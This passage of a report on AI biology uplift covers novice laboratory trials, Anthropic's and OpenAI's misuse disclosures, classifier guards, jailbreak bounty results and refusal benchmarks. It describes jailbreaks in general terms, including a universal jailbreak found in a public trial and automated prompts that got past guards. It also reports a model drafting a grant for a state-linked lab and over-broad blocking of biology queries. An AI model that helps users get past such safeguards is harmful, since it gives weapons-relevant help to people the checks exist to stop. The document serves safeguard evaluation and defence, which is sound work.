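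Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift trials should observe in detail how people use a model rather than rely on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will always be too small. Their own observations revealed, for example, that in early sessions an AI system that could speak and see kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But observation cannot show how much a model changes the success rate, and a much larger trial was already under way.

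Active Site, a research non-profit, ran that trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without classifier guards. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked independently on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

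The researchers told volunteers what to achieve but not how. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the finished samples and shuffled them so that graders could not tell which group each came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing Tasks 2, 3 and 4 (the "core set"). The researchers lowered the pass mark for Task 4 after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have set it to favour one side.

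Four of the 77 people who had models completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models, gave a P value of 0.759.

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Task 2 came closest to significance, with 53 people completing it with models and 42 without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session, the difference on Task 2 was significant, with 51 of 64 people completing it with models and 40 of 64 without. This second comparison deserves less weight because the people who stay in a trial may differ between the groups despite random assignment, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

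Hong and colleagues also divided Tasks 2 to 5 into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage is counted many times. The results still suggest that models helped people get started.

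### What four completions against five can show

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core set (about 14 and 31 people). Groups of this size gave them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only nine people completed the set, and the number of completions matters more here than the number of participants. With so few completions, as Active Site pointed out, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

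If the models had doubled a novice's chance of completing the core set, from 6.6% to about 13%, then on average 10 people in the model group would have finished, compared with 5 in the control group. The test that Hong and colleagues used gives a P value of 0.14 for those numbers, so the trial would have found no significant effect. With 5 completions in the control group, the model group needed at least 13 to reach significance, or about 2.6 times the control group's rate.

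A true doubling could have produced 13 completions by chance, but usually would not. The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size is called its power. Hong and colleagues estimated their trial's power at about 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling, so a trial like this would miss a doubling nearly two times in three. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is correspondingly wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. At the control group's rate, those limits correspond to about 1 and 13 completions in the model group.

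The trial's results leave a doubling of the success rate possible but make a rise of 10 percentage points unlikely. A rough 95% range for the difference between the groups runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Righetti's calculation for lone attackers assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates who could do a demanding piece of laboratory work by 10 points, which is above this range. The comparison is loose because most of the volunteers were students who had not yet graduated, but models of that generation do not seem to have had the effect that Righetti assumed.

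Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This is weaker evidence than the registered result, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished and because it assumes that the effect on one task helps predict the effect on the others. Together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and make it unlikely that the models tripled novices' chances of success.

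A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the trial had also settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. Forecasters had expected 12% of the control group to complete the core set, nearly twice the actual figure. Later trials can use the actual figure to plan how many volunteers they need.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

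*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials of February 2026, called them the most rigorous attempts yet to study the subject empirically. The trials used different measures, which makes their results look further apart than they are. On Task 2, for instance, the completion rate was 1.25 times as high with models, but the odds of completion were 1.8 times as high, and the odds figure is the one to compare with Zhang and colleagues' 4.16. The completion rate on Task 2 could not have quadrupled, because more than half the control group completed the task.

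Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference between the two results, because their ranges barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues' result implies that models made novices between 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate, while Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is between 0.74 and 2.62 times.

The age of the models is not a good explanation for the gap either, since both trials used models from roughly the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory volunteers also got two newer models as they came out, but the second arrived four days before the trial ended. Age better explains why Zhang and colleagues found a large effect when RAND and OpenAI, which tested models from 2023, had not.

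Tacit knowledge probably explains more. A person answering a question at a computer can copy down what the model wrote, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Active Site compared answering questions to memorising a driver's manual, which does not show that someone can drive. Volunteers in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn practical skills better by watching than by reading. Yet the control group did much better than expected on Task 2, which the researchers had thought depended heavily on tacit knowledge. Novices with eight weeks and access to videos may acquire more of that knowledge than sceptics assume, with or without AI.

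Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a question set, where a wrong answer loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question. A laboratory error can ruin a week's work, and a volunteer who does not recognise it will probably repeat it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people using models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident in an answer, which suggests how often errors might go unrecognised. Hong and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to have asked for the right ones.

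A longer trial could narrow or widen the gap between the model group and the control group. The laboratory volunteers had about 156 hours, far more than anyone in the computer-based trial. In that time, a determined person with a search engine can find most of what a model would have told them on the first day, so the control group can catch up on information. But eight weeks was too short for most people to finish, and since the model group had moved further through the steps, more time might have turned its lead into completions. A longer trial with the same design would show which effect is stronger.

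Some of the laboratory volunteers used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a model can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. According to METR, the trial measured a combination of what the models could do and how well people could use them, so it might underestimate what a more skilful user would achieve. This is plausible, but two results count against poor use as the main explanation for the trial's findings. Volunteers who used the models more were no more likely to complete Task 2, and novices in the computer-based trial improved a great deal even though they also used the models badly, scoring well below what the models achieved alone.

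Over the eight weeks, volunteers who had models came to think the models had helped them less than they first believed, while volunteers without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the difference was not simply due to the work wearing one group down. Asking people whether a model would be useful is therefore likely to overestimate uplift.

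A third group could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give these laboratory novices a model and a colleague who is skilled at using it but knows no biology. Any improvement over novices who had only the model would come from better use of the model. If the third group still did no better than the controls, a lack of practical skill would be the more likely obstacle.

The laboratory trial also omitted parts of a real project that could change the result in either direction. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to complete a whole project. A real project would give novices more ways to fail, but it would also involve more planning and searching, for which models were most useful in the computer-based trial.

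### Trials with 2026 models

In April 2026, alongside its planning trial on novel threats, Anthropic reported another written trial of Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were again PhD-level biologists from outside weapons and defence work. They had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

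The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The 6 who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical failures.

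It is odd to compare an average with a limit here, because an attacker needs only one plan that works. If ten plans had no critical failures and two had 15 each, the average would be 2.5, which would raise no concern even though ten of the twelve plans could succeed. Using an average made no difference in this trial, since even the best plans would have failed. It could matter with a stronger model, and limiting the share of plans without critical failures would solve the problem.

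Anthropic also had the model write five plans with no human involved. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the plans the biologists wrote with its help. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people often add little to what a model can do alone, and extends it from novices to people with doctoral training. The samples are small, though, and such averages can be unstable. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group that later used its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

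No published laboratory trial appears to have tested a model released in 2026. The strongest evidence that models give novices little practical help therefore comes from models well over a year old, and it applies to current models only if they are no better at guiding someone through physical work. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

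Trials will probably continue to lag behind model releases. Developers launched four leading models while Active Site's trial was running, and companies typically release a model within a few weeks of finishing it. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The METR author considered a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposed that a standing team run a large trial of several models about twice a year, with developers using cheaper tests in between. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the volunteers are in place.

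Under this schedule, a developer might release a model months before a trial found that it needed stronger safeguards. METR's author accepted that delay only for releases that a developer can partly reverse, by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls. A developer loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before the release.

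## What developers have seen in real use

Volunteers in an uplift trial do tasks that researchers assign, so a trial can measure how much a model helps with a task, but not whether people outside the trial want to do it or what they do when a model refuses. A developer that runs its model as a service can observe some of this in its own records. In the formula for expected harm, trials mostly help estimate the chance of success, and usage records give a rough idea of the number of attempts.

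Developers' records have large gaps. A developer cannot see what users do in a laboratory, or their conversations with its open-weight models on other systems. Even on its own service, it learns only about the cases that its filters or investigators flag.

Developers could in principle estimate how many suspicious research projects they miss by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to count. Suppose a classifier flags 20 such projects in a month, and investigators working separately find 15, including five of the classifier's 20. The investigators then seem to find about a quarter of all such projects, which would put the total at about 60. The two methods together found 30 different projects, so they would have missed about 30 more. The true number is probably higher, because a user careful enough to escape one method is more likely to escape the other.

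### Five cases among working scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of it is about cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda. The biological part describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also have helped in developing weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

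The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries. In each case, users had bypassed controls meant to keep people in certain regions from using Claude.

| Case | Who was involved | Why intent was unclear | Did safeguards block the work? | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military-institute grant | Researchers seeking money for work at a military institute | They appeared to be civilians, and the work could also have served medicine | Yes at first, but Claude later helped to edit related documents | Banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities |
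| Weeks-long project | A researcher with a credible institutional background | The findings could have helped public health as well as an attacker | Partly, by confining the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the user |
| One-hour grant application | An applicant linked to a state-associated laboratory | The stated purpose was scientific, but the knowledge could serve either end | No | Banned the account |
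| Medicines project | A researcher with state support | The declared goal was new medicines | Largely not | Banned the account for breaking regional rules |
| Vague progress reports | A researcher in a national programme | The purpose seemed mostly medical, but the researcher wanted some details kept vague | Largely not | Banned the account for breaking regional rules |

Claude gave at least some help in all five cases, and Anthropic's filters stopped the initial requests in only one. For the one-hour application, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole document. Much of the press coverage said that Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts, which is true in the sense that the company eventually closed the accounts.

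The weeks-long project is the best evidence in the report that filters can limit help without stopping a project. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with weaker models, because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models cover that kind of work. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The estimate is based on the company's own reading of the conversations, without a comparison group, but it is consistent with Anthropic's test results for the weaker models.

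Anthropic assumes that a novice would need help for weeks or longer, so a brief lapse in its safeguards would do limited damage. That holds only if the company notices lapses quickly, and in the case just described, a user kept up a conversation for several weeks before losing access. The lapse may have mattered little because the user was a trained scientist working with weak models, but a novice with a stronger model might keep access for as long. Closing an account may not end the help either. In the military-institute case, the people who had provided access to Claude were back within days of the ban, and the research continued.

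Anthropic closed the accounts in the medicines and progress-report cases because the two scientists had broken its regional rules, not because of their research. Its published grounds for the bans would not have applied if the scientists had worked in a country where Claude is available. The filters let most of their work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these projects concerned new compounds.

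### Working out what someone intends

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody the way a comic-book villain would. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, also quotes Klein on the military-institute case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic argues that users who openly say they want to do harm are often not very sophisticated, because capable ones would present the work as ordinary science. If so, investigators will most easily identify the people who are least likely to succeed.

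For everyone else, investigators have to rely on indirect signs, and the signs in these cases all have innocent explanations. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, about them. Koblentz pointed out that armed forces, including those of the United States, fund research on infectious diseases because these threaten their troops. The research in Anthropic's report concerned existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but a scientist may also do it to get the best available tools. Another specialist, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

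The request for vague progress reports is perhaps the most suspicious detail in the five cases, but scientists also describe unpublished work vaguely to protect it from rivals. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, who funded the work, what else the institution did and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in that country. Little of this is likely to appear in a chatbot conversation. A company can look up some of it, but a government with an intelligence service is much better placed to find the rest.

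Even knowing everything a user intends might not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation whose ultimate aim was to produce biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science, so knowing these researchers' intentions would have revealed no wish to do harm. This favours treating the most dangerous information as a dissemination problem, because the harm in such a programme depends on where the results go, which the user may not know.

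When investigators search a large population for a few hostile people, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 want to make a biological weapon. An automatic check flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It will flag 90 hostile users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users is a threat. If reviewing each flagged user takes an hour, the reviews will take about six people a full year.

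A second sign helps a great deal if it is unrelated to the first. If 90% of hostile users show it, but only 1% of the innocent users already flagged do, 81 hostile users and 100 innocent ones will show both signs. In practice, the signs tend to occur together even in innocent users. A virologist at a military hospital will set off checks for both sensitive topics and military links, for reasons unrelated to weapons. The second sign then rules out far fewer innocent people than the calculation suggests.

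### The wider count and Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder noted that the company did not say how many did. If "most" means more than half, the number could be anywhere from two or three to 17.

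The count also depends on where Anthropic looked. It started from institutions it already regarded as adversarial, so it could learn something about how their staff use Claude, but not how common such research is among other users. The sweep was also a poor way to find lone attackers, the subject of Righetti's calculation. All five published cases involve trained people, most of them with institutional backing, who resemble the expert groups in Anthropic's second risk model more than the novices in its first. The cases do not rule out attempts by novices, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and novel and says they are not typical of misuse.

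Anthropic concluded that the cases do not show that Claude has brought a biological attack close, but do show significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" who persistently get access to Claude. The first conclusion has less support than the second. Anthropic gave a detailed estimate of Claude's help only for the weeks-long project, and it acknowledged that help across the dual-use cases ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". The cases give no reason to think an attack is near, but they cannot rule out one that Anthropic failed to notice.

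The other conclusion is that filters alone cannot separate harm from benefit in expert work. Anthropic wrote that when nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It therefore wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. The conclusion holds whether or not any of the five scientists was dangerous. If all of them were honest, a stricter filter would have obstructed legitimate research, and if one was not, the existing filter let that person through. Vetting can also fail, because a scientist at a respected institution can pass a background check while working, knowingly or not, for a weapons programme.

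### Reactions and the problem of checking

Two former American officials who read the report before its release were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

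Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic had said it did not know whether the research was for weapons, and Koblentz told Gounder that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, it had to a state weapons programme. The disagreement may have more to do with their prior beliefs than with the cases. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and wants to deny their researchers access to such models. Someone who believes this will reasonably find ambiguous research more worrying. But Anthropic did not name the countries involved, so readers cannot tell how far Weber's belief applies to these five cases.

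Other reactions were about who had made the decisions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but called it bad news that both were voluntary. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press report, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun was uneasy about companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. He was speaking about AI companies in general, but these cases are good examples because Anthropic alone decided which scientists looked suspicious, when to cut them off and how much the public would learn.

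The bluntest complaint is that outsiders cannot check any of this. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an unnamed X user who wrote that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are. An anonymous post carries no authority, but the complaint about verification is correct, because nobody outside can contact the scientists or read the conversations. The two officials who saw the report in advance reviewed Anthropic's account, not its records.

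Other kinds of misuse are easier to check because they leave public traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) names the supposed think tank that the campaign promoted and describes its website, so readers can look for it themselves. For one of the cyberattack cases in its September report, Anthropic could point to Microsoft's separate July account of the same method of theft. A biological project may leave no public trace unless someone publishes the results.

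Anthropic has a fair reason for its secrecy, since naming scientists it does not accuse of anything could put them in danger. An independent auditor could read the case files in confidence and confirm that the conversations took place, that the filters behaved as described and that Anthropic had not left out cases that made it look worse. The auditor would be no better able than Anthropic to discover what the scientists intended. Until such an audit takes place, the report's admissions deserve somewhat more trust than its reassurances, because a company that wanted only to advertise its vigilance would have had little reason to reveal that Claude had given some help in every case.

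### What is known about OpenAI's users

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* made public a larger set of cases at OpenAI, in an investigation whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges, and people familiar with the matter said the experts judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the newspaper that it reports requests to the police when it considers the danger credible and real, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

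The number is hard to interpret. OpenAI said that most of the requests were about poisons, which are a much older and smaller-scale danger than an epidemic, and the accounts give no separate figure for biology. People also ask such questions out of curiosity, for a novel or because they are thinking of harming themselves. The period is uncertain too. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another summary of the investigation, published by The Decoder, dates the requests from that summer onwards, not only to that summer.

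According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI internally rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. If this account is accurate, seeing problems in real use did not automatically make OpenAI more cautious, although the summary does not explain why the company changed the rating.

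Leaks and official reports are likely to be biased in different directions. A company chooses cases that it can present as successes, or at least as lessons, while employees who talk to a newspaper are often those most worried about what they have seen. Having both is useful, provided that readers do not count the same events twice. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of the same newspaper story, with a headline that leaves out the poisons, so it does not independently confirm the events at OpenAI.

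OpenAI has since published its own figure of more than 200 cases referred to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure may include several biological cases or none. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The figure would be far more informative if it were broken down by type of threat and by what the police found when they followed up.

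The same announcement describes two ways to handle the problem of intent. When someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information the person could misuse, which depends on inferring what the person wants. For questions about past mass attacks, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail, whatever their age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. OpenAI has in effect stopped trying to infer intent for these questions and treats the answer itself as the hazard. The new limits concern violence and weapons in general.

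### Attacks and the part a model played

None of these disclosures attributes a completed biological attack to a model's help. The head of MI5 said in October 2026 that terrorists had not yet developed biological weapons with AI, and Volz reported in September that past examples of biological misuse had come mostly from research settings. These statements cover only what people have detected and made public, so they cannot rule out failed or secret attempts.

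A case outside biology suggests how hard it would be to establish a model's part in an attack. Pearl recounts a *New York Times* report that members of the extremist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot for advice on modifying motorcycles, which they later used in an attack. Pearl thought a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much. In a biological case, police or a court might recover the conversations and establish which answers the attacker received. They would still have to work out what the attacker could have done without those answers, and with only one attacker, they would have no control group for comparison.

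## Safeguards on models offered as a service

A developer usually cannot tell what a user intends, or determine afterwards how much an answer contributed to an attack, so it has to limit what its model gives out. If it runs the model as a service, it can put several controls between the user and the answer. Few of these controls work on an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### Usage rules and refusal training

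Users of a commercial service agree to written rules about what they may do with it. The rules don't stop anyone willing to break them, but the company can close an account for breaking them without having to show that the user meant harm, as Anthropic did with two of the scientists in its September report.

In refusal training, developers use many example requests, each paired with the kind of response they want, to adjust the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to decline dangerous requests and answer the rest. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the trained model does not always refuse when it should, and some inputs, called jailbreaks, still draw out answers that the developer wanted it to withhold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a Claude model relying on its own training blocked only 14% of 10,000 prompts that the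 company had generated to get past safeguards. Ordinary users may not need such elaborate prompts, since nearly 90% of the novices with models in Zhang and colleagues' trial showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards of mid-2025.

### Turning written rules into a filter

Because refusal training is unreliable, developers add classifier guards. To train its guard, Anthropic starts with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the kinds of content to allow, such as a recipe for mustard, and to block, such as a recipe for mustard gas. A language model uses these rules to write many invented requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the guard does not depend on a particular language or phrasing. Anthropic then adds harmless requests written by a contractor and trains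 the guard on the whole labelled collection.

An advantage of this method is that staff can change the guard by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a revision. The company launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because working out how to separate the harmless ones would have delayed the model for everyone else by weeks or months. Over the summer it rewrote the rules with expert advice, described harmless uses in much more detail and retrained the guard. In the company's tests, the new guard intercepted about 85% fewer biology requests.

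Anthropic's guard still blocks more than clearly harmful content. It also covers dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. This policy is much broader than the company's 2025 policy, when it told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that it wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. The August announcement says that the new guard still generally catches harmful and dual-use content but gives no figure for how much it misses, so readers can't weigh the reported benefit to harmless users against any loss of safety.

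### Where to set the blocking level

A guard typically produces a score for each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering it catches more dangerous requests and also blocks more science. Suppose a service receives 10 million biology requests a day, 100 of them from people who want to make a weapon, and the developer can choose between three settings:

| Setting | Hostile requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Hostile share of all blocked requests |
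|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 7% |
| Medium | 95 | 10,000 (0.1%) | 0.9% |
| Strict | 99 | 200,000 (2%) | 0.05% |

The medium setting blocks 95% of hostile requests and allows 99.9% of harmless ones, yet more than 99% of the requests it blocks come from harmless users. As with the flagged accounts in the previous section, this is because so few users are hostile.

Moving from loose to medium stops 15 more hostile requests, but blocks 600 more harmless ones for each hostile request stopped. Moving from medium to strict stops only four more hostile requests, and the number of harmless ones blocked for each rises to 47,500.

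Whether that price is too high depends on how much the answers would help an attacker. Rearranging the inequality from the first section, blocking a group of requests does more good than harm when the hostile share of the group, *p*, is greater than

*b* / (*b* + *u* × *H*).

With the figures used there (a one-percentage-point rise in the attacker's chance of success, and a harm a billion times the benefit of one honest answer), blocking is worthwhile even if only one request in 10 million is hostile, so the strict setting is easily justified. If the model raised the attacker's chance by only a thousandth as much, the cut-off would be about one in 10,000, which would still justify the medium setting but not the strict one. People who disagree about uplift will therefore disagree about where to set the guard, even if they agree on how accurate it is.

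A developer can also reduce the harm done by mistakenly blocking a request. When the guard on Fable 5 intercepts a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An honest user then gets a weaker answer instead of none, which lowers *b* and makes a wide safety margin easier to defend. Opus 5 still needs adequate safeguards of its own, since Anthropic treats it as capable of helping with known threats.

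### Attempts to break the guards

The most important weakness to look for is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a subject. If a novice would need dozens of answers over several weeks, as Anthropic assumes, a jailbreak that works only once would not help them much.

For a 2025 study, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the safeguard they were testing was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

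Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. Of the 10,000 generated prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with the guard. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could have been chance. The guard required 23.7% more computation. The study's two most attractive results came from different systems, since nobody got past the earlier version in 3,000 hours, while it was the later version that hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests.

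A public trial in February 2025 went less well. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get past the guard and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The guard held for five of those days. By the end, four participants had obtained answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that real attackers would not have the automatic grader that told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and that it had not repaired the guard during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week and would have no reason to tell Anthropic what had worked.

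A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a redesigned system that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, instead of checking the two separately as the old one did. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one, a little under half the rate. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive. If the two designs were equally weak, two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would turn up in the new one about a quarter of the time.

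Checking whole exchanges was about 50% more expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the work into two stages. A cheap first check covers all traffic and passes anything doubtful to a more accurate second check, which makes the decision to block. In an early version about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version the first check is a linear probe, which calculates

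*q* = σ(**w** · **h** + *c*).

Here **h** is a list of internal values that the main model already computes as it writes, and the developer fits the weights **w** and the constant *c* to labelled examples. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. During training, the developer averages the totals over a run of neighbouring words so that a single alarming word will not trigger the probe.

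The final system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single-stage version. If the 2025 and 2026 cost figures are comparable, it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic ran it alongside its live service and found it would have blocked 0.05% of traffic, about an eighth of the 2025 figure. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

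That is a good result, but it partly reflects who took part. Participants in the reward programme failed to break an intermediate version completely, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two methods of the kind that had been a problem for the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some extra protection, but because the two scores differed, Cunningham and colleagues expected that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

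### Account monitoring and rewards

A patient attacker could still get past a guard that, on its own, stops 95.6% of jailbreak attempts. In 50 independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 89%. But more than 40 of those attempts would usually fail, and a company that watches for repeated failures could close the account long before the attacker finished. Anthropic told TIME that it removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models.

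Monitoring of this sort is good at catching people whose failed attempts set off alarms. It is much less likely to catch someone who already has a working method, because that person sets off few alarms. Companies therefore pay outsiders to report such methods before anyone can use them. By the time of TIME's article, Anthropic's programme had turned up one universal jailbreak, and the company had fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. A single report might mean that few weaknesses exist or that few people were looking, so the hours and attempts in the formal studies are more informative than the number of rewards.

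### What refusal benchmarks measure

The jailbreak studies concern people who try to defeat the safeguards. Several benchmarks published in 2026 instead measure what models refuse when nobody is attacking them, using both harmless and dangerous requests.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses research prompts in matched sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same protein design task, but one concerns a harmless human protein, another a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the third a protein from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin, so any difference in refusals within a set should reflect the level of risk rather than the type of task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents longer tasks, some adapted from published studies and some fictional, with a hazard that only careful analysis would reveal. *BioTIER*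 (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio project, sorts questions by who should receive an answer.

| Benchmark | Contents | Systems tested | Lowest and highest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 141 prompts in 47 matched sets | 19 models | 0.1% to 94.6% of all prompts |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 legitimate tasks, 46 with a hidden hazard | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7% to 74% of legitimate tasks, 1% to 62% of hidden hazards |

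The ranges show that developers disagree about what to block. One developer's strictness may therefore achieve little, because a person can try another model if one refuses.

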